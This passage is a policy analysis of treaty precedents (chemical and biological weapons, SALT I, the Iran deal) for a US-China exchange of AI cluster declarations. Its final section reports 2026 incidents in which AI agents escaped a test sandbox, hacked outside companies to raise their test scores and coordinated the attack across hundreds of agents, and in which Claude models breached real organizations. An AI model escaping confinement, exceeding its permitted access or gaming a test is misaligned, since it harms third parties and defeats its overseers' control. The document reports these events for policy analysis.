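*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by the State Department news service Washington File, has the full speech. Mahley's main argument was that relevant sites are harder to count in biology than in chemistry. For economic reasons, companies make chemical weapon precursors in a limited number of plants, which need recognizable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. A plant's absence from a country's declaration is therefore suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work, and Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, in places that changed often.

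A declaration would therefore list an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. In a hypothetical country that had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 and received ten visits a year, inspectors would see one site in a thousand each year. Mahley added that most visits would be in countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be building weapons.

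Mahley also raised the risk to trade secrets. In biotechnology, he said, a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and its equipment layout can show a competitor why the plant is so efficient. A company could hide things from view during a visit, but it could never be sure what an experienced inspector had worked out. He added that hiding too much might look like guilt and invite false accusations. Mahley was speaking for the government, so his speech is weaker evidence of what drug companies wanted than Webber's letter is of what chemical companies wanted.

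Biodefense raised a harder problem. The United States had described the largest program of any country in the talks, so it had the most to expose. Declaring all biodefense work would reveal weaknesses and methods, but leaving some out would give another country room to hide a weapons program. Mahley admitted that the draft already included several protections the United States had demanded, and those demands probably caused some of the weakness he complained about.

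Some countries also wanted members to end separate export controls once the protocol took effect, which Mahley said was unacceptable. The Senate influenced the outcome without holding a vote, because Mahley also objected that parts of the text broke conditions that American diplomats had described for years as necessary for ratification. He could not predict that the United States would join even if the draft had been a good one.

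Not everyone in Washington agreed. Former ambassador James Leonard, a witness at a House subcommittee hearing two weeks earlier, thought the protocol was clearly imperfect but argued that completing it would improve American security, according to a note accompanying Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). The administration promised alternatives. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that these were meant to avoid risks to biodefense, commercial secrets and export controls, roughly the interests Washington had wanted to protect.

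### Which differences explain the outcomes

The chemical industry had clear incentives to support its treaty, while Mahley described only drawbacks for biological companies. But industry support was not enough to ensure ratification. The chemical treaty nearly failed in September 1996, even though *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from that year, already described the manufacturers' association as unconditionally in favor.

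Industry support may still have been necessary for the chemical weapons treaty. Helms's case against the treaty relied heavily on harm to business, and Webber's testimony gave undecided Republicans an answer to it. The margin was eight votes, so a hostile chemical industry could probably have defeated the treaty. The biological protocol offers no similar test, because the administration rejected it before companies had to lobby senators over a final text.

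Ease of verification matters too, though senators did not insist on certainty. Their resolution recorded the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor the chemical convention. Supporters did have a plausible account of how declarations would help, and former President Bush endorsed it in a letter quoted in the Congressional Record (1996). He was convinced that the treaty was effectively verifiable without burdening legitimate business. Mahley's figures made that claim much harder to defend for biological weapons.

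The president's support best explains the timing. The chemical treaty made little progress while Clinton neglected it. After the near defeat, his administration approved a plan in December 1996 and then campaigned for the treaty across the executive branch. The election and the deadline also helped. In the biological case, President Bush's administration ended the matter, which required no Senate vote. But the change of president does not explain everything, since Mahley said that American negotiators had raised the same concerns from 1995, when Clinton was in office.

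Two cases cannot show how much incentives, verification and presidential support each mattered, because all three favored the chemical treaty and worked against the biological protocol. The evidence is strongest on the White House's role. White House opposition was enough to stop the biological protocol, and the chemical treaty needed active White House support to pass even though industry already backed it.

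### How far the comparison fits AI clusters

For verification purposes, large AI clusters resemble chemical plants more than biological laboratories. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, because training the most advanced models takes huge, visible and expensive sites. The supply chain is also narrow. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. A very large data center missing from a country's register would raise questions, as an undeclared chemical plant does.

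This depends on the threshold. The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered only very large sites. A threshold as low as the MIRI draft's would also cover many small sites, where owners can move or replace the equipment within weeks. Mahley's objection about numbers and changing locations would then apply to AI almost unchanged. Belfield also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. If developers learned to train them across many scattered sites, the comparison with chemistry would weaken.

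A chemical plant needs particular equipment to make weapon precursors, but a computing cluster can use the same chips to train a harmless model or a dangerous one. A declaration that also covered how a cluster is used would face this difficulty, much as the biological protocol did.

The comparison with AI is weaker on industry incentives, because chemical exporters feared penalties from foreign governments and AI companies face no equivalent. Belfield suggests that access to advanced chips could persuade countries to join an agreement. This works on countries that import chips, but the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing and its companies design the leading chips, so nobody can cut off its access. Foreign governments could in principle refuse to buy cloud services from companies whose home country made no declaration, but this would seriously threaten a hyperscaler only if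 several large markets acted together.

The deadline would be hard to reproduce for the same reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention was going to take effect with or without the United States, and American companies would have suffered if the country had stayed out. A register of the world's largest clusters would have little value without the American ones, and US officials would know that.

When the Senate voted on the chemical convention, the United States had already given up chemical weapons and controlled the exports, so the treaty extended existing American practice to foreign rivals. An AI agreement would instead give hyperscalers a new duty at home as well as a new disclosure abroad, because no federal reporting rule is in force. The chemical case suggests that they would be easier to win over if they helped draft the terms, but that takes time, and the chemical manufacturers' association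 had about 20 years.

Trade secrets lie somewhere between the two cases. Facility agreements, lists of forbidden data and a right to compensation could all carry over to data centers. Mahley's remark about capacity is more worrying for AI, because capacity is what a compute declaration would report. Screens and locked doors can't protect a number that the company has to declare. Compensation might not reassure Congress either, since a leak about a leading developer's plans could cost the Treasury far more than one about a chemical plant.

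If a compute agreement allowed inspections, senators would probably ask for versions of the 1997 conditions. A rule against sending samples abroad could become a rule that operating logs and model files stay in the United States. This would work if inspectors could do their checks on site. A presidential right to refuse inspections would do more damage because, as with the nuclear exclusion clause, China would expect the same right.

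The Senate would probably also set a condition on export controls. In 1997 it made President Clinton certify that the chemical convention would not weaken American controls, and in 2001 foreign demands to abandon such controls helped defeat the biological protocol. China objects to American restrictions on chips and might ask for them to be eased in return for declaring its clusters. Such a concession would make a declaration much less appealing to senators who see the controls as the main way to stay ahead.

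Presidential support carries over most directly, since no agreement can reach the Senate unless a president sends it. The chemical treaty also benefited from its Republican origins, because Clinton could tell Republicans that Reagan had proposed it and Bush had signed it. Biden's reporting rule had no such history. A compute agreement negotiated by a Republican president would start from a better position, though 26 Republicans still voted against the chemical treaty.

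## How SALT I and the Iran deal avoided a two-thirds vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 67 votes in the Senate and got 74. Two presidents concluded major weapons agreements without needing a two-thirds vote. In 1972 Richard Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve SALT I's limits on missiles by an ordinary joint resolution. In 2015 Barack Obama made non-binding promises to Iran that he could carry out under existing law. A president who wanted an international declaration of computing clusters could try either route, but only Nixon's could also require companies to report their clusters.

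### Nixon's missile agreement

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses indefinitely. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty.

The State Department (1972) advised Nixon to send the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses, because the second was "limited in scope and time". Reporters found this confusing. In a briefing transcript from the Ford Library, the White House press secretary explains that the missile limits were an executive agreement and not a treaty, although the president wanted Congress to support them by resolution. Congress dealt with the resolution in six weeks:

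- August 18: the House passed it by 330 to 7.
- September 14: the Senate adopted an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson by 56 to 35, then passed the resolution by 88 to 2.
- September 25: the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4.
- September 30: Nixon signed it.
- October 3: the agreement entered into force.

The vote totals come from Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* and Voteview's entries for the Jackson amendment, Senate passage and the final House vote. The last two dates are in the agreement's text as published by the Federation of American Scientists (1972).

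The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty in August, also by 88 to 2, so Nixon did not need a statute to get around hostile senators. His precedent shows that Congress can approve an arms agreement by statute, but not that this works for a president who lacks 67 votes. In 1972, ending a filibuster also took two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate lowered the threshold to 60 votes in 1975, so such a statute is now easier to pass there.

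Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state and a critic of the talks, objected that the agreement left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. The administration replied that American warheads, bombers and technology compensated for this. According to a press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". His amendment was a request for the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. It left the Interim Agreement unchanged, so the Soviet Union did not have to consent. The next major agreement, SALT II, set equal ceilings, though the Senate never voted on it.

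The United States has far more computing power than China, so equal limits of the kind Jackson demanded would restrict it more than China. A senator skeptical of an AI declaration would be more likely to demand that it never lead to caps. Congress could include that demand in a resolution approving the declaration, just as the Senate could include it in a treaty's resolution of ratification.

SALT I required much less disclosure than a cluster register would. Each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Each government could choose to give further information to a joint commission, but didn't have to. The two governments also agreed to respect the limits while awaiting approval, so Nixon was already observing them before Congress voted.

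In the same resolution, Congress endorsed parts of a declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, including a promise to avoid military confrontations (U.S. Congress, 1972). Congress could similarly endorse a non-binding promise on AI in the statute that approves a binding exchange of data.

### Obama's deal with Iran

Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 14, 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran also promised to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. The IAEA therefore received a fuller declaration of Iran's nuclear activities through a deal that the Obama administration regarded as a set of political commitments.

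Obama could give Iran the promised sanctions relief without a treaty or a new statute because Congress had written the main sanctions laws to let a president waive them.

In March 2015, before the talks had finished, 47 of the 54 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders that Tom Cotton of Arkansas had organized. The senators warned that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved, and that a future Congress could change its terms. They also suggested that Obama had little chance of getting a treaty through the Senate.

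Congress then gave itself a right of review through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and which Obama signed in May 2015. The act required him to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress, whatever its legal form, and barred him from lifting the statutory sanctions during the review period. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and overriding the veto required two-thirds of both houses.

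Under the act, the Iran deal could survive with the support of only 34 senators or 146 members of the House, enough to sustain a veto, whereas a treaty fails if 34 senators oppose it. Obama never had to use his veto. On September 10, only 58 senators voted to end debate on disapproval, two short of the 60 required, so the deal went ahead even though a majority of the Senate opposed it.

On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, as the 47 senators had warned a later president could do. By November he had restored the sanctions without a vote in Congress. Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits in 2019.

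Republican presidents have continued to make non-binding agreements with adversaries since the episode. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a memorandum of understanding with Iran, signed in Islamabad on June 17, 2026, among the instruments that the Trump administration has reported as non-binding. It also lists a multilateral text on the responsible military use of AI, so the State Department has already used this form for AI.

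The Iran deal is only a partial model for a cluster exchange. Obama offered sanctions relief, which he controlled, whereas in a cluster exchange the United States would largely be offering information that belongs to companies.

### The statute on arms control agreements

Nixon's choice of a joint resolution was consistent with a law that Congress had passed in 1961. The current version, 22 U.S.C. 2573 (*Policy formulation*, 2021), bars any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant manner, unless the action takes the form of a treaty or Congress authorizes it by further legislation. Until Congress added the condition about military significance in 1994, the law covered limits of any size.

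When asked about changes to the ABM Treaty, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996) cited this section as evidence that a statute can take the place of a treaty in arms control. It pointed to SALT I and to American participation in monitoring and peacekeeping in the Sinai, which Congress approved in 1975 and again in 1981. The House clerk's lawyers had reached the same view in 1985. Both offices had an interest in this view, since it gives presidents a second way to get an agreement approved and gives the House a vote.

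The Senate has taken a stricter position in its own resolutions, and some scholars support it. Mulligan cites John Yoo, who argues that the Constitution requires treaties for arms control because the subject falls outside the powers it gives Congress as a whole. No court has settled the question, and SALT I remains the best evidence that approval by statute works in practice.

On a plain reading, section 2573 does not cover a declaration that only lists clusters, because a government that lists a data center can still build another. Most of the chips would also belong to companies, not the armed forces. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion mentions a helpful precedent, the 1963 agreement to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which created a channel for information and took effect without Senate approval. A political commitment fits the section's wording even less, because it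 does not legally "obligate" the United States to do anything.

A president acting alone might also argue that the section covers only actions taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", and that he was relying on the Constitution instead. Congress would almost certainly reject that argument, because it would let presidents avoid the section whenever they chose.

The case for applying the section depends on what the list contains. If it included military and intelligence clusters, commanders might decide not to build or move computing capacity they would have to reveal, and senators could call this a limit in practice. Senators could also argue that a declaration is mainly useful as preparation for caps, citing the Additional Protocol as a precedent. This reading is weaker, because the section concerns a duty to limit forces, and changing plans to protect a secret is not a duty. It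 would be stronger if the agreement required the Pentagon to give notice before building or moving a cluster.

An agreement that capped the number of chips the Pentagon could have, rather than only requiring it to declare its clusters, would limit the armed forces directly, much as SALT I limited launchers. The remaining dispute would be whether the limit was militarily significant, and a cap far above anything the Pentagon planned to build might not be.

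Commercial clusters are harder to classify. Chips in a hyperscaler's data center are not armaments in the ordinary sense, but the armed forces rent some of them, and the White House treats leadership in advanced computing as a matter of national security. The classification would make little practical difference, because a president would need legislation anyway to stop companies from exceeding a cap, and the same act could supply the authorization that section 2573 requires.

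### What the president has to tell Congress

Presidents make most international agreements without the Senate's consent. By 1972, some had made agreements without telling the Senate, including ones on military aid and bases that a congressional subcommittee had uncovered. Congress responded that year with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send it the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of entry into force but did not require Congress to approve the agreements.

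Non-binding promises stayed outside the act for another 50 years. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, wrote in Lawfare that the 2015 Iran deal was probably the most prominent agreement to avoid the reporting duty this way. Congress closed much of the gap with an amendment that took effect in September 2023. The department must now report monthly on binding agreements and significant non-binding instruments, once after officials conclude them and again after they take effect. It must explain the legal authority for each and publish most of them within 120 days.

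A yearly exchange of cluster lists with China would almost certainly count as significant. The department's criteria include whether an instrument affects the rights of people in the United States and whether it creates a new risk for the whole nation. If officials disagreed, the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee could bring the exchange under the act by written request. The senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did this in April 2025 for an arrangement to detain deportees in El Salvador, and the department then submitted the text.

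The exemption for defense and intelligence authorities could defeat such a request, and it may cover many agreements. In the Cato Institute article *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, Molly Nixon (2026) reports that the Pentagon identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when three scholars sued for its records. No equivalent exemption keeps binding agreements from being reported to Congress, although the State Department can deliver secret ones on paper and keep them off its website. A president who wanted to hide an exchange could therefore do so more easily through a political commitment run by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies than through a binding agreement.

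The department often misses its deadlines even when the duty is clear. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) examined 311 unclassified agreements and instruments that it reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The auditors found that:

- the department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles;
- it missed the 120-day deadline for publication about half the time;
- it used one general statement about the president's constitutional powers as the legal basis for the non-binding instruments;
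- it did not ask agencies to confirm that they had reported everything.

The last finding means that the list of 311 may have been incomplete. In one case, Congress learned of an agreement almost five months after officials concluded it. With a similar delay, Beijing could receive the first list of American clusters before the Senate knew about the exchange.

Late reporting does not cancel an agreement. Congress has twice withheld money from unreported agreements, in the late 1980s and from 2005 to 2007, but each time the restriction ended once the State Department sent the text. Lawfare's publisher has sued the department for failing to publish texts on time, and on August 31, 2026, a federal court let most of the case proceed. If the publisher wins, the department will have to publish the texts the law requires, but most information about an exchange run under intelligence authorities would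 probably remain secret.

### Leaving without Congress

A 2020 Justice Department opinion on the Open Skies Treaty was apparently the executive branch's first public claim that Congress could not restrict a president's decision to leave a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 2023 Congress nonetheless prohibited the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, apparently the first law of its kind.

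Congress could put a similar clause in a compute statute. Courts might be more willing to hear a dispute about it than they were when President Carter ended the treaty with Taiwan, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges can decide whether a statute intrudes on the president's foreign affairs powers. But anyone who sued would have to show a particular injury, and courts have often ruled that members of Congress cannot. Hyperscalers would be the most obvious plaintiffs if an agreement harmed them, but they would be very unlikely to sue to preserve an agreement that sends their data abroad.

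The Office of Legal Counsel noted in 1996 that a president's authority to terminate a treaty would not imply authority to increase US obligations under it. On that reasoning, even if a president could end the exchange of declarations alone, he could not agree alone to a much lower threshold that added hundreds of smaller clusters, unless the approved text allowed such changes.

Withdrawal would also leave domestic law in place. If Congress had ordered companies to report their clusters to a US agency, those companies would still have to report after a president stopped sharing the information with China, unless the statute made reporting depend on the exchange. The next president could resume the exchange without building a new reporting system. Obama's successors had no comparable domestic duty to rely on after 2018.

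### A yearly exchange of cluster lists with China

Suppose the United States and China agreed that every January they would exchange lists of all clusters with computing power equal to at least 100,000 H100s. Each entry would give the cluster's location, owner and total computing power. The agreement would include no caps or inspectors.

A president acting alone could begin by declaring the government's own clusters. He commands the agencies that run them and can declassify most of what they know. He could add private sites that officials identified from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and could ask hyperscalers to disclose the rest voluntarily.

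Confidential company data would be harder to send, even if the government already held it. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause protects information companies supplied under that law, possibly including answers to the January 2024 survey. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. It is unclear how much current data agencies hold on private clusters, and the survey answers are almost three years old. A list based only on existing files would probably miss new sites and misstate the capacity of others.

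China could produce much of such a list itself. Official confirmation would still have some value, but China would have little reason to declare its own clusters accurately in return for an American estimate.

The table compares the four legal forms for this exchange. The entries are inferences from the precedents and statutes above, since no president has tried any of these forms for cluster data.

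| Form | What the president could do alone | What would need Congress | What would remain if a later president left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Promise the exchange and send data he may lawfully release | A duty on companies to report | Nothing, beyond data already exchanged |
| Sole executive agreement | Make the same exchange binding, on uncertain authority | A duty on companies to report | Nothing, beyond data already exchanged |
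| Congressional-executive agreement | Negotiate the text | One act could approve the exchange, compel reports and permit their release to China | The domestic reporting duty, unless the act ended it |
| Article II treaty | Negotiate the text and ratify it after the Senate consents | Two-thirds of the Senate, then almost certainly an act to compel reports | The domestic reporting duty, unless the act ended it |

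A sole executive agreement looks like the least attractive choice for the White House. It would invite a constitutional challenge without giving officials more data than a political commitment would. The State Department has relied on the president's constitutional powers alone for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information, so a president might cite those as precedents for rules on how each side stored the other's list. But neither agreement involved giving a rival information about private American companies.

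A congressional-executive agreement would suit this exchange best. The president would need Congress to require companies to report in any case, and the same bill could approve the international duty. A treaty would add a harder vote without producing more information. Its main advantage would be that senators who regard the exchange as arms control would have less reason to complain that the president had bypassed them.

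Nixon's interim agreement suggests a way to combine the forms of agreement. A president could start with a political commitment that covers only federal clusters and voluntary company data and expires after a few years, and ask Congress for a reporting law in the meantime. If Congress refused, the exchange of declarations could continue only in its limited form.

Opponents could try to pass a law like the Iran review act, but Congress would have less leverage over the first stage. In 2015 it could freeze sanctions relief, the benefit Iran wanted most. A president who already held the cluster data could send it unless Congress passed a bill prohibiting the transfer, which he would probably veto.

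Congress could also attach a restriction to a spending bill that the president was reluctant to veto. In 2011 it barred the White House science office, now led by Kratsios, from using its funds for bilateral dealings with China. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban could not apply to some diplomatic meetings, and the science office held them. GAO found afterward that the science office had broken the law.

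China was a party to the Iran deal and saw the United States leave it, so its negotiators might ask for an exchange that Congress had approved. A permanent reporting law would be the most useful assurance Congress could give them, because a president can abandon an agreement much more easily than repeal a statute.

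## The AI incidents of summer 2026 and the response in Washington

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into other companies' computers during a test. By the end of the month, senior people at several AI developers were asking the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. The months that followed are the closest thing to a test of whether a shock can reverse American resistance to a compute declaration. By late November the administration had signed a voluntary accord with six companies and opened an AI dialogue with China, but neither step required anyone to declare a cluster.

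### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, when they escaped a locked environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they hacked at least two companies to score higher on the test. These were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

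On July 30, Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios.

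A register of clusters would not have prevented any of these incidents. The agents belonged to well-known American companies that failed to confine them properly, which a list of chips would not have shown. The incidents therefore made a better case for controls inside AI developers, and for quick warnings between governments, than for declaring clusters. An attack by agents that nobody could trace might have made a stronger case for declarations, because governments would have wanted to know which clusters could have run them.

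The White House was already intervening in the release of advanced models. Trump's June order encouraged developers to voluntarily give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials also used compulsion. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had spent two months restricting advanced models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

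So the administration was willing to restrict AI companies case by case, but outsiders could not easily tell what standard it applied. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models, arguing that Congress needed full access to it while drafting its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A compute declaration would instead require fixed duties that other governments could read and rely on.

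### What the AI developers asked for

On July 28, employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", organized by two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The technology news site Notebookcheck reports that the signers include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies.

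The signers wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes this passage at length. Their one request, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduces in full, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. In his sympathetic commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi interprets this as a call to prepare mechanisms for later use, not to change the pace now.

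The request does not mention compute, clusters, declarations or verification. The tools it refers to could include a register, since governments that agreed to slow down would need a way to check on each other. But they could instead be shared tests for new models or limits on automated research, and the signers presented their request as building on existing work to monitor the release of models. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the signers had the administration's policies in mind, and an official could agree with all of it and still oppose every specific duty.

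Amodei was more specific in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on September 12. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

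None of the three steps, as ANI summarized them, would require declaring or verifying compute. Evaluators inside a company might well learn how it used its clusters, but they would not be working for a government. Of the three steps, global cooperation could most easily grow to include a declaration.

The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI on September 23. It is unconfirmed whether either man asked governments there to declare or verify compute. They chose the forum the administration trusted least, and Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI the same day.

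These appeals are weak evidence that hyperscalers would accept a declaration. They came mainly from AI developers, and the Google and Meta staff who signed the employees' statement did so as individuals, which does not commit the companies that own the data centers. The appeals also concerned the speed of research, and a company can want help slowing down without wanting the Chinese government to know how many chips it has.

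### The White House Accord

Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. By mid-September he had also rejected new guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On September 29 he nevertheless signed a document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the White House also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to:

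1. monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and make sure that they do not hack other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

The promise about hacking closely matches what had happened in July, so the Accord looks like a response to the incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which has no legal meaning. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

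The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes an argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive the public, could punish a signatory for breaking its public promises. Cato likes the commitment's flexibility, including each company's freedom to choose its auditor, but says the text does not specify when the government may intervene, on what grounds or with which tools.

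The Accord does very little of what a compute declaration would do. The auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four promises commits the companies to sending information to the US government, let alone a foreign one. An auditor might learn which clusters a company had used to train a model, but would have no duty to pass that on. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the largest owners of data centers, did not sign. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but such a law would cover controls and audits and would not give Washington a list of clusters.

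The Trump administration did not revive mandatory reports on clusters after the summer's incidents, although the Biden administration had proposed them before anything comparable had happened. This suggests that a president's views on regulation influenced cluster reporting more than the incidents did, though the comparison is imperfect because Trump may have thought that audits dealt better with runaway agents.

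### The talks with China

Xi visited Washington in the last week of September. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the fact sheet announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents.

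The announcement left most of the details open, and the two governments had apparently agreed to have a channel before designing it. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A week after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel in the preparatory talks, said that the United States would propose an incident warning system to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

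Trump gave conflicting accounts of what China wanted. Before the summit he wrote that China shared his wish to leave the technology as it was, according to Mint. Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic newspaper report, also reports him saying both that the leaders discussed the subject at length and that they did not spend much time on it. If Trump believes Beijing wants to halt American progress, that would be a serious obstacle to a declaration, because he would have little reason to send it a list of the sites where that progress takes place.

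Xi sounded more cautious about the technology, saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts this with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. In the remarks that these reports quote, Xi did not offer to declare China's clusters either.

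### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. In his prepared remarks, quoted in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

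Everything on that list concerns models and how people supervise them. A government can explain its best practices, such as how it tests a model, without revealing where the model runs or how many chips it needs. Bessent warned that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. But he also said the need to work together on "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, which leaves room for other subjects later.

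Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations can rent in overseas data centers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a later interview in which Bessent said that such remote access "has been curtailed". In the same weeks, the administration was willing to discuss model testing with China but sought to deny it compute. The new limits also give Washington a reason to learn who rents which chips abroad, and it can seek that information through export enforcement without owing China anything in return.

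In a speech to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and said the United States would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Taken literally, "anything to control" AI would include much more than an international regulator. But in the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" and said that governments had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

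He accepted one restraint, at least orally, when he met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower rule would still allow a commander to leave many smaller decisions to a machine.

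VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had urged cooperation to keep AI under human control, but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

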